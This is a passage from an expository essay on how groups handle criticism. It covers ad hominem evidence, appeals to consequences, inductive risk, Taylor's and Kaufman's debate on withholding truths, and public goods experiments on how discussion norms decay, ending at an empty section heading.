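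Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem*, examined an extreme ad hominem argument, that something must be bad because Hitler favoured it. On a Bayesian view, the strength of this argument depends on how much more often Hitler favoured bad things than good ones. In three experiments, people's judgements varied with the factors that matter in the theory.

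*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared attacks on a scientist with attacks on the science. In the study, 439 students and then 199 American adults read unfamiliar claims from named scientists, such as that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with a sentence of criticism. Participants rated their attitude to each claim on a six-point scale, and the table shows how far each criticism lowered the average rating.

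| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this research | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist has a financial interest in the result | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Colleagues consider the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| The scientist's degree is from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |

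The first four criticisms did not differ reliably from one another, and the last two had no clear effect. The readers had only a scientist's word to go on, so they had good reason to care about past fraud. Treating a consultancy fee as seriously as a missing control group is harder to defend, because a paid consultant may have run a good experiment, while a study without a control group provides almost no evidence about the foot powder. Readers seem to have reacted to signs of dishonesty but overlooked signs of incompetence, even though a sloppy researcher's results are less reliable.

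Barnes and colleagues note that 91% of anti-vaccine websites allege conflicts of interest in medicine. If hinting at a financial motive damages a study's credibility as much as criticizing its methods does, and takes far less work, people who want to discredit sound research have little reason to learn methodology.

### Why a group might ban evidence

A group can do better by keeping facts about speakers out of most discussions, even when those facts are evidence and people weigh them sensibly. A rule about ad hominem arguments has to account for how people will act when they expect personal attacks, as well as what listeners should conclude from one.

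The main harm from personal attacks is that people stop speaking up. The pharmacist may have an excellent case, but if raising it means having her ambitions, her divorce and a mistake she made in 2019 brought up, she may decide to correct the dose for her own patients and leave the table uncorrected. In the earlier model of the feedback loop, half of the people who noticed an error spoke up, and the group's stock of errors settled at 200. If personal attacks halved that share, the stock would settle at 400. Nobody could trace the increase to a single attack, because there is no record of the objections people chose not to raise.

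There is less direct evidence that attacks silence people than that they hurt. Among the psychology professors surveyed about taboo conclusions, fear of insulting labels ranked well above fear of dismissal. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* found that climate scientists described public criticism and attacks as "relentless" and relied on dark humour to cope. Some people probably respond to this strain by keeping quiet, but the scientists in the review had kept working.

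Personal attacks also take up time the group needs for the question. The committee can settle in ten minutes whether the table matches the trial report, but it could argue for a month about whether the pharmacist is bitter without proving it either way. She would have to defend herself, and her friends would attack the chair. Accusations of bad motive can end a discussion before anyone has answered the criticism.

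The attacks are also weaker evidence than they look, because the attacker chooses what to look for. Suppose a determined opponent could find something embarrassing about 80% of unreliable people and 60% of reliable ones. Finding something then multiplies the odds that a person is unreliable by only 1.33, so a 90% chance that the pharmacist is reliable would fall to 87%. Listeners who hear that story but not the equally embarrassing one about the chair will probably overreact. *Establishing a taxonomy of potential hazards associated with communicating medical science* describes critics who attack scientists' qualifications but seldom apply the same scrutiny to claims on their own side.

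An article in Scientific American describes "poisoning the well", which means attacking a person's character before the audience has heard or seen anything from them. Its example is reminding people who have not yet seen Tom Cruise's new film that he is a Scientologist. People warned this way may never find out that they would have liked the film or, in a debate, accepted the argument.

If Bhatai and Oaksford are right about jurors, a group cannot rely on its members to disregard a remark they have already heard, even if the chair of the meeting rules it out of order. A norm against personal attacks therefore protects a discussion mainly by discouraging people from making them.

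### Why the ban should not be total

Walton (2012), in *Personal attack in argumentation*, considers personal attack inherently dangerous and emotional but sometimes legitimate. A group that banned every mention of the speaker would have no way to assess claims that rest on the speaker's word. Nobody could tell a hospital committee that the person who wrote a favorable report on a product had taken money from its manufacturer, or that a doctor describing 40 recovered patients had invented patients before.

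Conflicts of interest can reasonably affect confidence in a finding because readers can't always check the data, although some researchers argue that only the data should matter. Researchers in the SCORE programme could obtain data for only about a quarter of the papers they assessed, and a funder's interest may affect which trials are published. The committee can take a conflict into account without assuming that the author is dishonest. It can ask for the data, look for unpublished trials, or wait for a study that somebody else paid for.

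Repeated dishonesty is a stronger reason to consider a person's record. Suppose that 2% of all papers in a field contain fabricated data, but the rate is 40% among papers by people already caught fabricating. An editor with time to check ten papers would expect to find 0.2 fabricated papers by choosing at random and four by choosing from the known offenders' work. These numbers are invented, but any large difference would justify the same choice. The editor uses the person's record to decide which papers to check, then judges each paper on the results of the check. A known offender's sound paper can therefore still be accepted, which would be impossible under a rule that nobody may believe a known offender.

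Van Eemeren and Garssen's theory counts most personal attacks as fallacies, but they accept that it is reasonable to challenge somebody who falsely claims to be an expert or trustworthy. Such a speaker has offered their own character as evidence, so others are entitled to examine it.

Walton's questions suggest that a group could let members raise a fact about a speaker if the claim depends on that speaker's word, if the members have evidence for the accusation, and if they ask only for less trust or more checking. This rule would exclude "She is only saying this because she wants your job" as a reply to the pharmacist's comparison of two documents, since anyone can repeat the comparison. It would allow "He has been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for eight years" when a doctor vouches for the drug from private experience.

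People will still try to pass off insults as legitimate questions about credibility. A group can reduce the temptation by routinely collecting the relevant facts. If every committee member declares their financial interests at the start of each meeting, the pharmacist doesn't need to accuse anybody, and the chair can't treat a question about the manufacturer's fees as a personal slight.

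## Appeals to consequences

The chair can avoid the pharmacist's question about the dosing table without criticizing her, by talking about what would happen if she were right or if people heard what she has to say. People call all four of the following remarks appeals to consequences, but they lead to different kinds of conclusion.

| The chair's remark | What it is about |
|---|---|
| "The table must be right, because otherwise we have been harming patients for a year." | Whether the dose is correct |
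| "The nurses work better when they trust the table, so let us trust it." | What to believe |
| "If the dose is too high, patients will die, so let us stop using the table until we have checked it." | What to do |
| "If this gets out, patients will stop taking the drug, so please keep it to yourself." | What to say |

Only the remark about harming patients for a year gives a reason to think the dose is correct, and it is a bad reason. The other three remarks may be good or bad advice, but even good advice of this kind doesn't change the probability that the dose is too high.

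### A bad outcome is not a disproof

Textbooks call the fallacious appeal to consequences the argumentum ad consequentiam. Van Eemeren and Garssen describe it as an illegitimate step from a statement of value to a statement of fact, such as from "harming patients is dreadful" to "the dose is correct". Harming patients would be equally dreadful whether or not the dose was correct, so its dreadfulness has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence about the dose.

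The fallacy has two variants, each of which resembles a sound argument. In the pragmatic variant, someone argues that a claim is true because good results would follow, or false because bad results would. The sound argument it resembles ends in a recommendation, such as "We should check the table every month, because that would prevent bleeding." Good results can support a recommendation but not a factual claim.

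The logical variant resembles a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim by showing that it leads to something false. The chair could soundly argue that the dose is not far too high because, if it were, the wards would be full of bleeding patients, and they are not. He commits the fallacy if he argues that the dose can't be far too high because the hospital would then have harmed people, which would be terrible but could still be true.

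In the Dutch ratings of reasonableness, the pragmatic variant averaged 2.96 out of 7 and its sound counterpart averaged 5.03. The logical variant averaged 3.92, just under the neutral point, and its sound counterpart, a proper reductio, averaged 4.39. Participants therefore firmly rejected the pragmatic variant but hardly distinguished the logical variant from its counterpart.

Ambiguous wording makes both variants harder to spot. Van Eemeren and Garssen point to phrases such as "should not be regarded as". If the chair says the drug should not be regarded as dangerous, he may mean that it is safe, or that treating it as dangerous would do harm. Someone using the logical variant can use words that can mean either "untrue" or "undesirable", such as "We cannot accept that." In an experiment, people found the pragmatic variant less unreasonable when its wording was ambiguous. A listener can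 ask which meaning the speaker intends.

Sometimes the seriousness of an outcome accompanies real evidence. Engineers check a bridge more carefully than a garden shed because a collapsing bridge could kill hundreds, so a new bridge is less likely to have a serious fault. The evidence in that case is the checking, so if the chair thinks that nobody would have let a dangerous table through, he should be able to say who checked it.

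### Pascal's wager

The 17th-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is a good bet. If God exists, the believer gains infinite happiness, and if not, the believer loses little. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite prize, gives an infinite expected value, so the bet is worth taking however unlikely God's existence is. One standard objection is that the same arithmetic favours any rival god who offers the same prize for a different belief.

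Pascal's wager offers no evidence that God exists, and need not pretend to. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, finds the same pattern in Plato's dialogue *Meno*. Meno doubts that anyone can successfully inquire into what they do not already know. Part of Socrates' answer is that people will be better and braver if they think they ought to inquire. Jeffrey treats this as a bet too. Suppose that knowledge is worth 1,000 units and a wasted effort costs 1. If the probability that inquiry succeeds is only 0.001, the expected value of trying is

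0.001 × 1,000 − 0.999 × 1 = 0.001

which is still just above zero. Jeffrey adds that "faith" in such arguments means committing oneself to a line of action, not accepting that a thesis is true. Socrates can go on inquiring while thinking that he will probably fail.

On this reading, the wager does not harm a group's accuracy and can improve it. A researcher may test a drug because success would be so valuable, even if it is unlikely to work, and nobody has to believe that it will. In Zollman's example of the four medical researchers, the group abandoned the better treatment because everyone who came to doubt it also stopped testing it.

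A belief held for its benefits does not track the truth. Someone who believes in God for the sake of the reward would believe even if there were no God, and nurses who trust the dosing table because trust is good for morale would trust it even if it were wrong. The hospital can get most of the benefit of that trust by having the nurses follow the table consistently while the pharmacist continues to check it.

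### How much evidence is enough

Consequences have a proper place in deciding when to act on a claim. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists must make such decisions as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb test would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

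The philosopher Carl Hempel later gave the name inductive risk to the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. One can calculate how it should affect a decision. Let p be the probability that the dose is too high. Let M be the cost of missing a real hazard, here by leaving a harmful table in use, and F the cost of a false alarm, here by suspending a sound one. Suspending the table is the better choice when

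p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a missed hazard is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 1% if a missed hazard is 99 times as bad.

Suppose that the three cases of bleeding make it 20% likely that the dose is too high. If keeping a wrong table does 9 units of harm and suspending a correct one does 1, the expected harm is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for keeping the table and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for suspending it. The committee should suspend the table, even though the table is probably right. The harms determine how likely an error must be to justify suspending the table, but they don't change the 20% probability that the dose is too high.

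A member who says "lives are at stake, so the dose is too high" has let the stakes change the estimate of whether the dose is too high, when they should change only the threshold for acting. People also do this without noticing, by rounding an estimate up to be on the safe side. Suppose the evidence supports a 2% probability that the dose is too high, but a worried member reports 10%. A committee with a 10% threshold will then suspend the dosing table. It will have acted as if a missed hazard were 49 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio nobody on the committee chose.

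People can also use high stakes to block a conclusion they dislike. The chair might say that suspending the table is such a serious step that the pharmacist must first prove her case beyond doubt. The formula can account for the harm of suspending the table, but the chair also has to say how bad it would be to leave a harmful table in use.

### Should scientists report only probabilities?

Jeffrey argues that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests on a sample make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The probability might be high enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but too low to justify inoculating children. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine, so there is no single amount of harm that would result from being wrong about it. The problem is worse for a scientific law, which may bear on thousands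 of decisions. In Jeffrey's view, scientists should assign probabilities and leave the choice of action to others.

Reporting the figure would serve a group well, because people who hear "20%" can each apply their own threshold. If the pharmacist reports only that the table is "acceptable", someone with more fragile patients cannot tell whether she would have called it acceptable for them.

Rudner had already considered the idea and rejected it. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is 20% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 20%, and has again had to decide that the evidence was good enough. One possible reply is that a person can be 20% confident of something, and say so, without treating any statement about probabilities as settled. But the scientist still has to decide when to stop collecting evidence and report a number, and that decision depends on what is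 at stake.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. She argues partly from the form in which advisers must communicate their results. For instance, an adviser who has to choose between "likely" and "unlikely" must decide which way to round a borderline probability, and one mistake may be much worse than the other.

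### Judgements made before there is a probability

Jeffrey's proposal also assumes that no one needs to make value judgments until the scientist has finished. Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists take inductive risks much earlier, when they choose a method, classify data and interpret results. Her example is research on whether dioxins, a class of toxic pollutants, cause cancer.

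A researcher who compares dosed rats with undosed ones has to choose a level of statistical significance. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. False alarms lead to needless regulation, which costs industry money, and missed effects lead to weak regulation, which harms people's health. Only a better study, such as one with more animals, reduces both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

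Classifying data takes judgement too. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study that became central to the regulation of dioxins. Pathologists have examined its slides of female rats' livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The US Environmental Protection Agency commissioned a second reading in 1980. In 1990 a contractor working for the paper industry assembled seven pathologists for a third. They disagreed about some slides and settled those by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules.

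Pathologists risk missing cancers if they count every doubtful growth as harmless, and raising false alarms if they count every one as cancer. Studies usually hide which animals received the chemical so that pathologists' wishes don't affect their diagnoses. This could not fully work here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the liver, and most of the doubtful growths were in the rats given those doses.

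Rats on the lowest dose of dioxin did not have significantly more tumours than undosed rats. This might mean that small amounts are safe, or that groups of only 50 rats were too small to show the harm. If the lowest dose gave cancer to one rat in 100, there would be a 60% chance (0.99^50) that none of the 50 developed a tumour because of it. Countries that assumed a safe level set limits about 100 times higher than countries, such as the United States, that did not.

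Some philosophers reply that whoever applies the science should weigh these consequences. Douglas answers that officials never see most of the choices scientists make, so if the scientists don't weigh the consequences, nobody will. But she says scientists need not consider the consequences of error when they are almost certain, or when a mistake would affect nobody outside their field, as in some research on beams of atoms. She also holds that values may help decide how to handle uncertainty but can never serve as evidence. For Douglas, wanting something to be true is as bad an argument for it in science as anywhere else.

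Douglas is right that scientists cannot avoid these choices, but they can often let other people reverse them. Suppose a pathologist finds nine clear tumours and six doubtful ones. If the report gives both numbers, a regulator who fears missed cancers can use 15 and one who fears needless rules can use nine. If it gives only a total, the pathologist has already decided for both regulators how to count the doubtful tumours. Nobody can list every small judgement in a two-year study, so some of these choices will always remain with the scientists.

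### "It's bad to say that"

The chair asks the pharmacist to keep her finding to herself but does not say that she is wrong, so showing that she is right does not answer him. Jessica Taylor wrote about this kind of objection in *Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences* (LessWrong, 2019).

Two characters, Carter and Quinn, are talking in a town square. A charity called People Against Drowning Puppies says it saved 2,170 puppies last year for $1.2 million, or $553 each. Carter has spoken to former employees and calculates that it saved only 138, at about $8,700 each. Quinn interrupts to say that it is bad to say this, whether or not it is true.

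Carter calls the remark a fallacy. Quinn replies, fairly enough, that people who want to do good should care about the effects of what they say. Carter concedes that bad effects can be a reason not to say something, although they are no reason to think it false. Quinn then makes the case for silence:

- The charity is a good one, so it ought to receive more donations.
- Carter's figure will make people donate less.
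- Carter is therefore causing more puppies to drown.

Quinn's argument assumes the belief that Carter is disputing. If the charity saved 138 puppies, it may not be a good charity, and the donations it loses might save more puppies elsewhere. When Carter points to the low figure, Quinn replies that saying so has already been shown to be bad. Quinn is using the conclusion to protect the premise it came from.

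Quinn has also moved the conversation to a much harder question. The charity's records and a few interviews would be enough to find out how many puppies it saved. To find out whether announcing the number does harm, someone would have to estimate how many donors will leave, where their money will go, how much good it will do there, and how other charities will behave if nobody checks their claims. Carter cannot settle all that in a town square, and Quinn claims to win by default until Carter does.

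Each time Carter tries to answer, Quinn also finds something new to object to. When Carter suggests that the charity was dishonest, Quinn says that if everyone made such accusations, there would be an all-out war of words. Quinn can raise such an objection in one sentence, but Carter needs a long argument to answer it, so they never get back to discussing the 138 puppies.

### How a belief protects itself

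Taylor mainly worries about what happens to Quinn's beliefs. Quinn thinks the charity is good, so evidence against it looks harmful to share. People then keep the evidence to themselves, and Quinn goes on thinking the charity is good.

An invented example shows how strong this protection can be. Suppose a group is 90% confident that the charity is good, and a check like Carter's would produce such a bad figure with probability 0.1 if the charity is good and 0.8 if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, hearing Carter's result should cut the odds that the charity is good from 9 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1, lowering the group's confidence to 53%. The same result from three independent critics should lower it below 2%. But if the group persuades each critic in turn to keep quiet because the charity is 90% likely to be good, its confidence stays at 90% however many critics come forward.

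Quinn's mistake is to calculate the harm of speaking from the group's 90% confidence before it heard Carter. At 53%, the case for silence is much weaker. The more confident a group is in a belief, the more harmful criticism of it will seem, so mistaken beliefs are most protected from criticism when the group is surest of them.

A belief can be well founded even where people may not dispute it in public, which casts doubt on the apparent rule that nobody may ever justify suppressing evidence against a belief by appealing to that belief. One reader of the dialogue gave the example of Holocaust denial, which is a crime in parts of Europe. The reader opposed these laws on other grounds, but the evidence for the Holocaust does not depend on them, because historians established it without such restrictions and many survivors remembered it themselves. Another participant replied that this holds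 only for people who have the unfiltered evidence. People who grow up after a ban have more trouble getting that evidence, so over time a smaller share of the public can justify the ban from what they know. Keeping the original evidence open to inspection would slow this decline.

### Weighing consequences when making rules

Taylor proposes that a group weigh consequences when it sets its general norms but not while it argues about a particular claim. For example, a group may decide that nobody should discuss other people's sex lives without their consent. After that, a member can object to a remark by citing the rule, and nobody has to debate how much harm that remark would do.

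Individuals may also decide to say nothing, since Taylor does not claim that people must voice every relevant truth. In the discussion that followed, she explained that members may bring up the effects of a statement, as long as everyone understands that this is a proposal to change the subject. The others can accept the proposal or carry on, and either way the proposal does not count against the claim. The pharmacist could reply to the chair, "We can talk about what to tell patients, but first I would like to know whether the dose is right."

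One objection is that discussing harm afterwards may be too late, because the damage is done once somebody has spoken. A participant suggested that a group could first settle whether a statement ought to be made and then return to the original topic, but Taylor thought this made silencing people too easy. The participant also suggested that members could give their reasons for silence at any time, and a speaker who found them unconvincing could give a short standard reply and go on. Taylor accepted a standard reply as one way of applying the proposal, provided people understand that the reasons for silence are not an argument against the claim. How well it works probably depends on the audience, since bystanders who mistake an unanswered objection for a refutation will press the speaker to answer it in full.

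Deciding by general rule helps because the people who write a rule, such as one on privacy, do not know which beliefs it will end up protecting, and they can take time to consider how it will affect the group's accuracy. But a general rule can still protect one side. Anyone who applies "Do not undermine good charities" has to decide first whether the charity is good, which is what Carter and Quinn were arguing about. Nature Human Behaviour's policy on research that could undermine the dignity of human groups has a similar weakness, because editors have to judge the effects of each conclusion. Taylor's proposal works best with rules that people can apply without knowing who is right.

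### The vaccine study

The blogger Jeff Kaufman objected to Taylor's choice of example in *Appeals to Consequences* (2019). He thinks Carter's statement plainly does more good than harm, because finding the most effective charities matters far more than what one charity raises this year. Readers will therefore side with Carter without considering the difficult case.

Kaufman offers a harder case, in which Carter is a researcher whose small study of a new infant vaccine has found more autism among the vaccinated children. Many people already believe, falsely, that vaccines cause autism, and this belief has done harm. If other researchers repeat the study and confirm the result, doctors can abandon the vaccine. If the researchers cannot confirm it, they can find out what went wrong. But if newspapers announce that scientists have finally admitted the truth about vaccines, parents may refuse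 unrelated vaccines and people will die of measles.

Suppose that before the study there was a 1% chance that the new vaccine causes autism, and that such a result is ten times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. The result raises the probability to about 9%. It is still 91% likely to be a false alarm, so a frightening headline would mislead most readers. But missing a harmful vaccine would be far worse than running another study, so 9% is ample reason to run one. Carter therefore has to tell the people who could pay for the study or carry it out.

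Kaufman therefore advises people to vary their openness with the audience. They should talk freely among friends and colleagues, who share enough background to understand a preliminary result and need somewhere to think without worrying about its effects. Carter should also inform the American drug regulator and other researchers. Some topics need care with a large audience that lacks the background. Between these extremes, Kaufman thinks most people can publish nearly anything in a post that is "sufficiently verbose, boring, or informal".

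Scientists have gone further and agreed not to publish. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep quiet about nuclear chain reactions because of what others might do with the knowledge, which would now be called an information hazard. He wanted to limit who heard the result, without asking his colleagues to doubt it.

### Replies to the distinction between audiences

Taylor answered that Carter should revise the old belief before using it to judge the harm. The new study is some evidence against the view that the vaccine is safe. Other researchers may have found the same thing and kept quiet for the same reason, which would make the published record more reassuring than it should be. This worry is small for vaccines already in use, because large studies of them have been published, but it is serious for a new product that only a few teams have examined.

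Another difficulty is that specialists rely on public information. Colleagues who meet in private to decide what to support have read most of their facts somewhere and verified few of them. If everybody simplifies what they publish, private discussions start from simplified material. One commenter replied that most of the harm comes from readers who treat public discussion as complete, and that it would be better to teach them that it is not. That would make readers more cautious, but they still would not know what writers had left out.

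People may also withhold a true statement to protect another true belief. A commenter on the *Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences* believed that advanced AI would make stopping global warming less valuable, but was willing never to say so. Many listeners would then doubt that advanced AI was coming, and the commenter thought it more important that they be right about that. A critic replied that an advertiser would reason the same way about people loyal to a rival drink. The method works whether or not the chosen belief is true, so listeners who learn of it have less reason to trust the speaker on either subject.

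Some participants wanted a separate place for truth-seeking, where nobody may object to a statement because of its effects outside. Others pointed out that people would bring their interests with them. The person who suggested this accepted the point, and proposed that members should not use the place to discuss organisations they belong to. That rule might suit a mathematics forum but not a hospital committee, which exists to discuss the hospital its members belong to.

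The most useful suggestion for Carter's original problem came from a commenter, who wished that Quinn had asked how confident Carter was that the charity was incompetent and dishonest. Carter should speak out at 90% confidence, but at 55%, a public accusation would disproportionately damage the charity in the 45% of cases where Carter had misread the evidence. If unsure, Carter could first ask the charity to explain, raise the matter privately with friends, or ask in public whether anyone can make sense of the numbers.

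This is inductive risk applied to accusations. If a wrongful accusation does twice as much harm as a justified one does good, Carter should wait until the probability that the accusation is justified passes 67%. Carter can give the figure of 138 puppies without waiting by saying that the calculation depends on information from former employees being right. That statement is accurate even if they were mistaken. The pharmacist can likewise tell the committee at once that three patients have bled and that the table gives twice the dose in the trial report, without being sure that anyone was careless. The committee has to hear her before it can decide what to tell patients.

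## How the norms decay when nobody enforces them

A hospital committee can agree that members should answer objections on their merits and still stop doing so within a year or two, even if nobody argues against the rule. Members may find that objecting is not worth the trouble, and the most careful ones may leave. Others may decide that the chair applies the rule only to people he dislikes, and those who still have doubts may keep quiet because everyone else does.

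Some of these explanations have better evidence than others. Experiments on cooperation are closely relevant to whether people will make an effort for a group's benefit, and psychologists have tested part of the explanation about silence. The explanations involving departing members and one-sided rules rest mostly on anecdotes and simple models.

### The critic pays and everyone benefits

Suppose the pharmacist loses 5 units by spending a weekend checking the dosing table and annoying the chair when she reports the error. The correction is worth 40 units, spread evenly over the 40 people who work on the wards. The hospital gains 35 units overall, but she loses 5 units and gets only 1 back. If she considers only her own interests, she will say nothing. Economists call a benefit that people enjoy whether or not they helped to provide it a public good, and someone who enjoys it without helping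 a free rider.

Caring about the patients reduces the problem without removing it. Suppose a correction is worth 10 units to each person who has noticed the error, and the trouble of reporting it is equivalent to losing 3. Each would report it if nobody else were going to, but would prefer a colleague to do it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In its symmetrical equilibrium, where everyone behaves alike and nobody gains by changing, speaking and staying silent must be equally attractive, which requires a 3 in 10 chance that all the others stay silent.

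If two people have noticed an error, each stays silent with probability 0.3, and there is a 9% chance (0.3²) that nobody reports it. If ten have noticed it, each stays silent with probability 0.87 (the ninth root of 0.3), and the chance that nobody reports it is 26%. An error that many people can see may therefore last longer than one that only two can see.

### Cooperation with and without penalties

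In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) studied how people behave when they can penalise free riders. They put 112 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it returned 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor. If all four contributed everything, each finished the round with 32 tokens. If one contributed nothing while the other three contributed everything, that student finished with 44 and the others with 24 each.

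The students played ten rounds like this and ten with penalties. In the rounds with penalties, they saw what each member had given and could pay to reduce anyone's earnings. One penalty point cost 1 token and took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. Ten points cost 30 tokens and took away all of them. Some groups stayed together throughout, while others changed members at random every round. The table shows the average contribution, out of 20 tokens, in the last of the ten rounds.

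| Groups | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Members changed every round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Members stayed together | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The students mostly penalised people who gave less than the rest of their group. In groups that stayed together, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two thirds of their earnings. Penalised members usually gave more in the next round.

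Some students played the rounds with penalties first. In the groups with changing members, contributions had held steady at about 12 tokens. They dropped as soon as the experimenters removed the penalties and were below 2 tokens eight rounds later, so ten rounds of giving had not created a habit that could last without enforcement.

*Punish or perish?* (Sigmund, 2007) describes a stricter version that Fehr and Gächter ran in 2002. No participant met the same person twice. People still paid to penalise free riders, though they knew that only strangers would benefit if the free riders improved. Contributions fell over six rounds without penalties and rose over six rounds with them.

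### Why contributions fall

Contributions in public goods games usually start at around half of what people have and then decline. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline to "imperfect conditional cooperation", meaning that many people will give if others do, but want to give somewhat less.

A small shortfall in each round is enough to erode contributions. If everyone gives 90% of what the group gave in the previous round, a group that starts at 10 tokens is down to 3.9 by the tenth round (10 × 0.9⁹), although nobody set out to exploit the others. If everyone gives 80%, it falls to 1.3.

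A committee's standards can slip in the same way. If each member reads the trial reports a little less carefully than the others seem to, the committee will end up barely reading them, though no member's decision will have looked negligent.

### How far the experiments apply to argument

In a discussion, arguing carefully resembles a contribution, and objecting to a bad argument resembles a penalty. The match is imperfect, because Fehr and Gächter's students could see exactly how many tokens each person had given, whereas people disagree about whether an argument is bad and tend to be lenient when they like its conclusion. The students also never learned who had penalised them, whereas a pharmacist who objects in a meeting has to go on working with the chair, so she has more to lose than the fee the students paid.

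Critics can benefit from criticizing. Popper relied on rivals who enjoy finding fault with one another's theories, and Merton described scientists as earning recognition for what they publish. Criticizing is less of a sacrifice in a field that rewards good criticism, but the reward is small if hardly anyone reads the criticism, as seems to happen with critical letters in scientific journals.

In *Reciprocity* (2012), Guala doubts that penalties like those in laboratory experiments hold real communities together. He accepts that the experiments reveal how people feel about free riders. But he found no evidence that members of the small egalitarian societies anthropologists have studied enforce cooperation by punishing one another when doing so leaves the punisher worse off. Historical studies show communities relying on institutions that coordinate punishment and reduce the burden on those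 who punish. Guala admits that the anthropological data are scarce, so the lack of evidence does not settle the matter.

People can also respond to free riders, without giving up much themselves, by refusing to cooperate with them. Guala notes that this works best when the group is small, its members expect to go on dealing with one another, and news of bad behaviour reaches everyone. Sigmund describes an experiment in which players could withhold help from free riders in a second game. These players used fewer of the penalties they had to pay to impose, aimed them more precisely at free riders, and got larger contributions. In an argument, the equivalent is to stop believing someone who has been careless, as the listeners in the pub did with Speculative Sam. This is easy in a committee of eight but harder on a forum with thousands of members, where few people remember who was careless last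 month.

The newest experiment also shows that cooperation does not always need penalties. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game at once, including its length, the group size and whether players could chat. They tested 7,100 people under 360 sets of conditions. Without penalties, people gave 73% of their tokens on average, compared with 19% to 38% in Zurich. Penalties raised the figure to 80%, but people spent so much on them that the groups' earnings, measured against what full cooperation would have brought, fell by 11%. The effect on earnings ranged from a 44% loss to a 43% gain, depending on the conditions.

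MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) reports that whether players could talk to one another was about three times as important as any other feature in predicting whether penalties helped or hurt. The students in Zurich could not talk, but people who are arguing can, so the Zurich results may exaggerate how quickly a discussion would deteriorate. One of the researchers, Abdullah Almaatouq, also warns of a large gap between these games and real settings.

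### Members who never object

Enforcement can disappear even from a group that starts with plenty of it, because enforcing a rule is a public good. Everyone wants the member who keeps misquoting a trial report to be corrected, but would prefer that someone else do it.

Sigmund describes a hypothetical population in which everyone contributes and punishes free riders. A few people then appear who contribute but never punish. They do slightly better than their neighbours because they avoid the burden of punishing the occasional free rider. Others copy them until too few punishers remain to deter free riders, and cooperation collapses.

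A committee member can argue carefully, never object to anyone else's arguments, and be popular. Nobody would call this a breach of the rules. If the group penalises people who fail to object, somebody then has to penalise those who don't impose the penalty, and so on. When Sigmund wrote, experiments had found no sign that people punish others for not punishing. Institutions avoid this problem by making enforcement somebody's job. An editor is paid to ask for corrections, and a committee can give one member the task of checking every quotation.

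### When the best members leave

Norms can also decay because the membership changes. In 2009 Yudkowsky compared good online forums to well-kept gardens and argued that they decay because their members will not defend them. In his account, someone joins who posts foolish comments, and the discussion gets slightly worse. The damage is greater if the newcomer writes well enough that others feel obliged to correct him, because he then takes up most of the conversation. The old members stay out of loyalty, but the forum attracts fewer good new ones. A second foolish member arrives, and the two start talking to each other. The members with the highest standards and the best alternatives then leave, which makes the forum worse for those who remain.

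A made-up example shows why a group may not react in time. Ten members write posts that score from 1 to 10 for quality, one member at each score, so the average is 5.5. Each member stays as long as the average is at least 45% of their own score.

- A newcomer whose posts score 0 lowers the average to 5.0, and nobody leaves.
- A second such newcomer lowers it to 4.6. The best member needs 4.5, so again nobody leaves.
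- A third lowers it to 4.2, and the best member goes. The average drops to 3.75, too low for the next best, who needs 4.05. The others follow one by one until only the three newcomers remain.

Excluding the first newcomer would have looked harsh, since he had done no visible harm. Yudkowsky thinks that groups usually reason this way, and that they also see exclusion as censorship and distrust anyone who claims the authority to exclude. He suspects that an old human instinct against letting leaders grow too powerful adds to their hesitation. He thinks academics underestimate the need for exclusion because high fees, grades and admissions already keep disruptive people out of their seminars.

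Yudkowsky's evidence is his own experience of running and joining forums, and he gives no data on who left, when or why. His claim is hard to test by watching a forum decline, because the best members might leave for other reasons and lower the forum's quality by leaving. A fair test would follow individual members of many similar forums, only some of which had received a wave of poor contributors. Until someone reports such a test, the example above shows only that the process could happen, if people leave for the reason Yudkowsky gives and nobody good replaces them.

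### When the moderates leave

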